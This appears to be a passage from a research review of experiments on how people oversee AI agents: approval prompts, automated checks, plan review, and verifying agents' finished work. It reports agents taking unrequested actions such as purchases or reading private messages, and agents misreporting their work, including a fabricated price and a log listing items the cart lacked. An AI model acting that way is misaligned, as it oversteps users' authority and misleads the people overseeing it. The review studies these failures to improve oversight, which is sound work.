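A fuller prompt is also less likely to be worth the time when threats are rare. Compared with the shortest prompt, the best one prevented about 31 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests and added about 17 seconds to a typical decision. If one request in 100 is unsafe, a user would have to read about 325 of the longer prompts to prevent one unsafe approval. That would take an extra hour and a half, and the user would also refuse about 19 more legitimate requests. Showing full evidence for every action makes sense only if the average harm from an unsafe approval outweighs the extra time and refusals. Most users would do better to reserve full evidence for the few actions that could do serious damage.

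More information can also make people too confident. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a new display of an agent's work. They found errors faster, but their judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

### When people approve what they didn't ask for

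Some approvals are deliberate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through the same simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

Participants who had to approve all 18 actions blocked, on average, 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. Others saw only the ten actions that an automated check referred to them. These included all seven unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them.

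People who set their own standing rules before the day began did worst, blocking 39.6% of unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They blocked reliably fewer than people who approved everything by hand, but not reliably fewer than people with the automated check. Yan also assigned some later recruits to this group without randomisation.

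In every group, at least 84% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be glad for an assistant to do. Between 21% and 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Once a user knowingly approves an action, the agent has authority to take it, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. The experiment shows what people will permit in a simulation, where the lounge pass costs them nothing.

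### Who should review routine actions

The case for replacing routine approvals with automated checks is that people do not review prompts as carefully as they are meant to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking about each action. Some users tire of prompts and switch them off, so for them the realistic alternative to an automated check is no review. An automated check also works at the same rate all day, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

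The argument for keeping people involved is that an automated check has no access to preferences the user never stated. Yang and colleagues' results show how often it infers them incorrectly. In Yan's simulation, people also disagreed about whether to buy the lounge pass or let the agent read their messages, so no single automated rule would have suited everyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its testers' 13.6% detection rate suggests that such a review won't work if it is just one more prompt in a long series.

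In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than constant approvals but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This protects the user even when every reviewer fails, but it rules out tasks that need such access.

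These arguments are compatible for most everyday work. If the user writes down the limits first and gives the agent access only to what it needs, an automated check can take over routine approvals, where people add little. The user can then make the few decisions that depend on their own wishes. The evidence is weaker for work outside programming. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its data come only from Claude Code.

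### Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

Having the user review the agent's plan can also reduce the number of decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more critically, although plans also contain more to disagree with. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing plans, actions or both improves trust and results.

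The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulation, first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. The experiment had 248 participants in four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Another could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

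Everyone did the same six tasks. In three riskier ones, the agent exchanged currency, paid a credit card bill and booked a television repair, and its initial plans were flawed. In the others, it set alarms, booked flights and planned a trip to Japan, and its plans were correct. The table shows how often the agent achieved the correct result.

| User took part in | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarms | Trip to Japan |
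|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Planning only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Execution only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Both stages | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the effects went in opposite directions on different tasks. Letting people edit the plan helped a little on the currency task, because the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them unless the user split the step. Editing made the results worse on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even with supervision, more than three quarters of the trips went wrong.

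Of the participants who could edit plans, 86% changed at least one, and 92% of those who could supervise the execution intervened at least once. But they had trouble knowing where to intervene. Among participants who saw the agent's plans but couldn't edit them, about 87% trusted the three correct plans to work, and about 87% also trusted the three flawed ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had no resolution, meaning it didn't distinguish the correct plans from the flawed ones.

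Taking part didn't make participants' trust better calibrated. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the rate was about 50% in all four groups. Participants who were more involved reported a higher mental load and less confidence. The researchers suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clear, well organised and covered most of the request.

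GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the success rates don't apply to today's agents. Some errors also came from the study's unusual rule that each main step could produce only one action, and participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. The finding about trust is more likely to apply to newer agents, since they also write fluent plans. Users reviewing a plan should check it against each requirement in the original request, because an overall impression of quality didn't help these participants.

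### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A supervisor may also have to protect the agent from the setting it works in. Many websites steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, with pre-ticked consent boxes, confusing questions or false claims that an item is about to sell out. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one such design. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight.

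Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance of manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes four tasks in which everyone avoided it with or without supervision. Supervised runs did better in ten tasks and worse in two. The largest gain was on pre-selected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Each task had only about 11 people in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by about nine percentage points.

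The study also compared people working alone with people supervising an agent, so it doesn't show how much supervision added to the agent's own performance. When Operator did the tasks without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those 11 tasks, supervised runs succeeded 91% to 100% of the time, which may be due more to Operator than to the people watching it. In the five where Operator asked, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but still failed to nearly half the time.

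Some of that improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Quitting counted as avoiding the manipulation, but it left the task unfinished.

Supervising the agent narrowed people's attention to what it was doing. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One participant accepted its choice of rubbish bags, but later returned to the site and decided they might be too small.

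Participants also found it demanding to watch the agent. Eight said they had to switch between a panel showing the agent's written plan and another showing its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants were watching recordings they could pause, with invented personal details and no money at stake, so supervising an agent live on a real account could be harder. They were happy to let an agent fill in forms or find settings, but when a decision involved money or personal taste, they wanted it to show them a few options and let them choose.

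## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

Someone who lets an agent work unattended has to judge it by its result and its trace. This is hardest when the work contains a silent defect, which is an error that no failed test or warning reveals. Two studies from 2026 closely observed people checking work and showed where their checks go wrong. In one, programmers received code with hidden faults, and in the other, employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web.

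### How people decide that a result is good enough

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or had seen the AI succeed repeatedly. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Under the decision model, users should also check less as an agent improves, but the interviewees often judged improvement by weak evidence. Several checked only whether the agent had finished and the program ran. One would give an agent a job, do something else, then try a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

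A long exchange with the agent didn't mean the user was being careful either, because the user might have typed only "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked. Some users knew they were cutting corners, while others realised it only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

Interviews can't show how many errors such habits let through, because people don't know about the ones they miss. The researchers therefore planted errors in the work of a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used the agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a customer's bill. In each set of three tasks, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third.

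Each function had to pass an automatic check before participants could submit it, and they knew the check covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. After three tasks, they saw how well their solutions had done, then completed three more.

The automatic check detected only visible failures, so it passed silently defective code as well as correct code. Half of the code that passed at the first attempt was wrong.

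### Where the checks broke down

The study produced 71 usable cases with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The table shows how many cases reached each stage of a successful check.

| Stage | Cases | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
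| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

Nearly everyone checked something, so a lack of effort explains few of the 43 failures. In six, the participant relied on the compulsory check alone. In 23, they added only a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. In these 29 cases, two thirds of the total, the participant tested no specific requirement. Of the other 14 participants, five tested a plausible but unrelated risk, five saw evidence of the defect without recognising it, and four recognised it but didn't manage to fix it.

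The billing task shows why a generic check often fails. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. A test can expose this error only if the correct and faulty code give different totals. The amounts below are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
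| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

A person who ran the second test could reasonably feel thorough, but only the third test exposes the error, and only to someone who knows that the total should be zero. An agent asked to check its work without being told what to look for has to decide that itself, and it may repeat its original misunderstanding, as the reviewing models did in Barres and colleagues' test. Letting an agent write the tests can still help if the user understands what they cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example for another task never mixed capital and small letters, tried a case that did, and found the defect.

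Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and participants fixed the defect in 9 of 12 cases. They did worst on a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. It also merged classes that didn't overlap, when one ended at 10:00 and the next started at 10:00, and only one of 12 participants fixed this. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low.

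The client-reply example in the decision model assumed that a check catches 80% of errors and saves an average of 9.2 minutes. If it catches only 39%, it saves about 4.5 minutes. That is still more than the 3 minutes the check takes, but most wrong replies would go out. A clean record would also be weaker evidence, because 30 results in which the check found no errors would be compatible with an error rate of about 24%.

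### Confidence, feedback and skill

Participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Average confidence on the six tasks ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50, although the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

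Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than others. A user who feels they skimmed more than usual should probably take that seriously, but feeling certain is of little use as a guide.

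Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from the ones they missed.

Seeing their first-round results seems to have helped participants, who then fixed 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but they recognised the defect through a relevant test in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Because more of their work was now right, they were less overconfident overall, but they still couldn't tell from their confidence which solutions were wrong.

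Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The results also revealed that the experiment contained hidden errors, and one participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Suspicion alone may not be enough to catch errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals checked an AI's analyses of marketing data. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI made mistakes and asked them to find some. They still often missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot.

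Knowledge of the subject seemed to help in the coding study. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the skill effect is very uncertain.

### After a visible failure

Several interviewees said an obvious error made them pay attention again. The experiment gave some support for this, and some evidence that the effect is brief. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

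Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the visible failure. If their extra alertness had worn off, they should have returned to about that rate instead of falling to one in 11. One success may have made them less careful than they were at the start, but chance could also have produced much of the drop. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though few tasks appeared in both groups.

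### Small errors in plausible web results

Users can test code by running it, but an answer from the web often has no equivalent test, so they have to compare it with its sources. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a browser, run code and work with files.

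In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the errors below remained after a person had supervised the work.

| Task | Wrong results | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetiser section |
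| Compare annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent made up a price for young visitors |

The participant with the wrong cart had read the log and believed it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The recipe error is harder to see because nothing in the finished file suggests that a recipe is missing. To find the error, the user has to check the website as well as the file.

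Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, and most of a typical trace is irrelevant to the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web agent runs and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. The average run had 12.3 steps, and only 3.1 of them were needed. The rest were mostly navigation, dead ends and failed attempts.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

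A summary can save the user from reading the full trace, but it may leave out the step that went wrong. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary with 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study. For each finished task, participants decided whether the answer was correct, and they could consult the full trace if they wanted.

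The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and marked which requirements the agent had met.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
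| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 23 judgements, so the specification's lead over the flowchart amounts to six more errors found. The designs were also tested on different tasks, which may have varied in difficulty. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, but participants' explanations help explain why the flowchart might have done worst.

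People who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. An agent can correctly decide to open the aquarium's website, read the prices and multiply by four visits, but then use an invented youth price, which a flowchart of those steps doesn't show.

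A reasonable-looking process is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong runs often look reasonable too. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise the user's confidence only from 70% to about 72%. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake by trusting flawed plans as much as correct ones before the agent acted.

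### How requirements and assumptions help

A list of requirements replaces the vague question of whether an answer looks right with specific questions the user can answer. If the user wanted the price of a Friday train ticket, one requirement is that the agent searched for Friday, and the user can check this in a screenshot. The list also shows what the agent failed to find, which a fluent summary may omit. In the coding study, most failures came before the participant had tested a specific requirement, which is when such a list should help most.

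Assumptions are choices the agent made because the instruction left them open, such as pricing a museum membership without guests. The agent's work may look right even if an assumption is false, and often only the user can tell whether it is true. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

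Participants found it hard to connect the specification's separate items to what the agent had done. They turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. They also spent more time with the specification, which may explain some of its advantage in finding errors.

### Does better evidence make people more accurate?

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the highlighted words and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

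Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, and that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.82 out of 7) than with the ordinary one (3.64).

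Green ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

The HANSEL experiment had a similar result. Its display gives users live copies of the web pages behind an answer, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people judge eight answers and correct them if necessary, half of them with this display. Those who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with the display and 168 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with the display. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

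A larger experiment suggests the gain in accuracy can be real. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students to judge web agents' answers with and without highlighted evidence.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 65% | 77% |
| Wrong answers detected | 60% | 70% |
| Right answers confirmed | 71% | 86% |
| Average time | 73 seconds | 67 seconds |

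The overall improvement was too large to put down to chance. Accuracy was also higher in the smaller experiments, by 4 and 7 percentage points, but they had too few participants to confirm gains of that size. They therefore don't show that better displays only make people faster and more confident.

The gain in the larger study may partly reflect how little information people had without the highlights. Some said they could see only the agent's output and had to guess what it had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants always had the full trace and could use a browser, so they had less to gain from a better display. Even with highlights, the students missed 30% of wrong answers. They took about 76 seconds to judge a wrong answer whether or not they had highlights.

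In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people using a clearer display answered questions about an agent's work 38% faster and got 93% right instead of 80%. But they were looking up facts, and a person can follow a trace and know exactly what an agent did without noticing that it was a mistake.

### When the checklist is wrong

If an AI writes the list of requirements, the user has to check the list too. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result, for example that a list contains no duplicates. The programmers had to say whether each assertion described its function correctly.

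Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For a function that finds the items two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% saw that the incorrect one was wrong.

Plain-English explanations brought no overall improvement. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and were more confident than with no explanation. A list of requirements that omits an important one could have the same effect, even if every item on it is true.

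Programming experience didn't predict accuracy in this experiment, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Skill may help people more when they can run and repair code than when they have to judge a line of logic by reading it, or the earlier result may be partly due to the study's small groups. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge such assertions, not how often current models get them wrong.

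### When users change their minds

All these experiments needed answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Everyday tasks are often less clear. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants decide what they wanted in their first study. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

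The researchers expect review to remain necessary even as agents improve, because an agent can follow the original instruction perfectly and still return something the user no longer wants or never thought to rule out. Clarifying questions can prevent some of this, and participants welcomed them, but users don't want to answer one about every small choice. Some choices come up only once the work has begun. For example, three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only.

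## Experiments on changed conditions and on teaching users the limits

A user may learn what an agent tends to get wrong, then move it to a website or office where it gets different things wrong. Tests have measured how far agents' success can fall after such a move, but no experiment appears to have followed users through one. The closest evidence on what people do comes from studies of tools that make a single prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers have used similar tools to test ways of teaching people a system's limits.

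### The same tasks on a redesigned website

An agent may do worse in a new setting only because the tasks there are harder. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the tasks and data fixed and changing only the website. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different eras of web design. The search box moved between versions, only some versions had tables of contents, and one version of the shop had pop-up advertisements. People completed 97.1% of the test tasks on every version.

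The agents were less steady. The table shows the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, before and after it was trained on another model's successful runs on particular versions.

| Versions used in training | Success on version 1 | Success on version 5 | Success on version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 5 only | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
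| 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 barely changed the model's success on that version but halved its success on version 5. A user who tried the trained and untrained agents only on version 1 would have found them about equally good and had no reason to expect the trained one to do so much worse after a redesign. Training on five versions raised success on the sixth, which the model had never seen, by almost seven points.

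How an agent read the page also affected its success. Across the versions, Qwen-3 VL 8B, which can process images, completed 20% to 28% of tasks when it received the page's code and 3% to 21% when it received screenshots with labels on the clickable items. People did equally well on all six versions, so users can't judge from their own experience how much trouble a redesign will cause an agent.

These models are small, and the best completed only 38% of tasks overall. Leading agents may cope much better with a redesign, so these results don't show how far their performance would fall.

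### New websites with new tasks

Other tests changed the websites and the tasks together. *GTA* (2026) tested two web agents, Browser Use and AgentOccam, on a new collection of sites. The agents had scored up to 82% and 45% on two older tests, but their success on the new sites was often below 20–30%. *GTA* suggests that agents had overfitted to repeated patterns in the older tests, though harder tasks could also explain some of the drop.

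Browser Use did even worse when a task combined two health websites, with success rates of 4.2% to 12.5%. The drop may come from having to complete two parts rather than from trouble moving between sites, since an agent that completes 30% of single-site tasks would complete two independent ones only 9% of the time.

*InfiniteWeb* (2026) compared two agents on automatically generated websites and on OSWorld, an established test of computer use. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.5% on OSWorld and 7.4% on the new sites, while Agent S2 scored 27.3% and 14.1%. The new tasks were harder, as even successful runs took more steps. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell by about 70% and Agent S2's by about half, a difference that a user would not have expected from their nearly equal OSWorld scores.

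None of these three tests isolates a change in the data or the people an agent works with, so they provide little evidence about moving an agent from a personal mailbox to a law office.

### Whether people notice the change

Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) was an early study of how people rely on machine-learning models under covariate shift, a change in the inputs that a system receives. Most earlier experiments on AI advice drew their test cases from the same data as the training cases, where the AI performs best.

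In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran randomised experiments with cases that were familiar to the AI and cases that were not. For example, an AI trained on older defendants might also have to make predictions about younger ones. Participants used the AI's predictions to judge whether defendants in two datasets would reoffend, or to identify people's professions from short biographies.

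In both sets of criminal cases, people agreed with the AI less often when the case was unfamiliar to it, and they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. With the biographies, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, although the researchers had expected people to have better intuitions about professions than about crime. People may become more cautious when an AI handles unfamiliar cases, but they don't do so reliably.

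On familiar cases, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar criminal cases, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI. People's judgement may therefore add more in a new setting, partly because the AI is weaker there.

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants could adjust an AI's numerical predictions, some of which concerned cases unlike its training data. These unusual cases needed larger adjustments, but people adjusted all the predictions by too similar an amount. For example, if ordinary predictions need a correction of 2 and unusual ones a correction of 10, someone who corrects everything by 6 relies on the AI too little for the ordinary predictions and too much for the unusual ones. People who faced a mixture of cases ended up 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best prediction as people who faced only one kind.

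People also need some evidence that the AI is doing worse. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people don't learn whether a model was right, they judge it by whether it agrees with them. A user in a new office may go weeks without learning whether the AI was right, and their own opinions are also less reliable there.

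It is unclear how far these findings apply to agents. Users have an advantage when they move an agent to a new job because they know the job is new, whereas participants in a prediction experiment may not know which cases differ from the training data. But the participants saw every case and made every decision, while a user might never see a message the agent misfiled. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence of how people treat a single result in front of them, but weak evidence of whether people would watch an agent more closely after moving it to a new job.

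### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

If people can't tell which cases are unusual, the software could flag them. In a second experiment, *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a warning on unusual cases and an endorsement on ordinary ones. The warning brought people 35% closer to the best prediction on average, the endorsement 28% and the two together 49%. If the two experiments are comparable, people with both messages would still be 1.2 to 1.4 times as far from it as people who faced only one kind of case.

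*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested whether people can learn to recognise inputs unfamiliar to a model themselves. Participants saw a score for how well each image, sound or motion recording matched what the model could interpret, then tried to pick out inputs that would score highly. The overlap between their picks and the high-scoring inputs, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data. This suggests people learned something about the model's range, especially with data they could easily interpret themselves. They were also more willing to act on a positive medical result when it had a high score, which helps only if the score is right.

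*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) found no evidence that alerting radiologists to an AI's unusually high or low confidence affected their accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. The alerts may have been too subtle, and they flagged only extreme values.

Warnings of this kind are meant for new settings, but they have two weaknesses there. If the whole office is unfamiliar, the software may flag nearly every message, leaving the user with as much to read as someone who approves every action. The software may also miss that the right answer has changed. A court circular can look just like the newsletters in the old mailbox, so a detector that compares only appearance would not flag it.

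### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely a result is to be right. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the results with a score of 80% are right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effects of misleading confidence. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, and its advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence.

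The label was well calibrated in eight puzzles (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), reversed in seven, and medium in the other five. The researchers measured overreliance as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. They measured underreliance as the ratio of how often people stayed wrong despite right advice to how often they corrected their answer. A ratio of 1 means that both outcomes were equally common.

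| | Well-calibrated labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Overreliance | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Underreliance | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Misleading labels increased both overreliance and underreliance, but underreliance rose far more. People usually kept a correct answer even when the AI confidently contradicted it, but they rarely accepted correct advice labeled low-confidence. Medium confidence led to the least overreliance (0.07), and underreliance was 1.44.

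Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were unreliable, because they rated advice with well-calibrated labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation for the errors is that participants just followed the labels. Misleading labels are low on right advice and high on wrong advice, so people who followed them would reject the right advice and accept the wrong advice, even without sensing that the labels were unreliable. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, so their difficulty may have affected the results.

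People don't always accept an AI's confident judgments, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI rated whether people were being deceptive. When it was very confident that someone was deceptive, participants' ratings differed from its rating by an average of 26 points in the high-accuracy condition and 40 in the low-accuracy one. When it was very confident that someone was truthful, the differences were 15 and 23. People resisted accusations more, and this can't be explained by extreme ratings leaving more room for disagreement, because the ratings were extreme in both cases.

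Showing people a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them cautious either. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) showed people a model's range of plausible values, which brought their answers closer to the model's prediction whether the range was narrow or wide. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's results. This could happen when people underuse good advice, since exaggerated confidence would lead them to accept more of it. It would do harm where the AI is often wrong.

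An agent's confidence score can also become misleading in a new setting, because developers calibrate it on past results. Suppose a user checks an agent's replies to clients only when it reports less than 97% confidence. In the old office, the unchecked replies were right 97% of the time, so 100 of them contained three errors. If only 80% are right in the new office, 100 contain 20 errors, and the score does not reflect the change. At 120 minutes lost per error, the total rises from 6 hours to 40.

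### When a system states where it is weak

A score doesn't show why a result may be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built a system that reports its past accuracy on similar cases. They trained a model to predict from census data whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. They then trained a second model on the first one's successes and mistakes to sort people into groups by how accurate the first model was for them.

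The study's 272 participants made 10 practice predictions and 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. For four of its eight errors, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were both below average, which gave people good reason to doubt the AI. For the other four, both were misleadingly high.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
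|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed a prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

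| AI's prediction | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +32% | +106% | +123% |
| Wrong, with a fair warning | +38%* | −39% | −45% |
| Wrong, with misleading reassurance | +31%* | +179% | +88% |

*Not statistically significant.

Both detailed displays clearly reduced underreliance. Their effect on overreliance depended on whether the warning was right, and they made no significant difference to it across all eight errors. Accuracy on similar cases seems to have misled people less than the confidence score did, but that difference could be due to chance. The overall figure of 80% led people to accept more right predictions but didn't help them spot wrong ones. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy, but these didn't produce appropriate reliance either.

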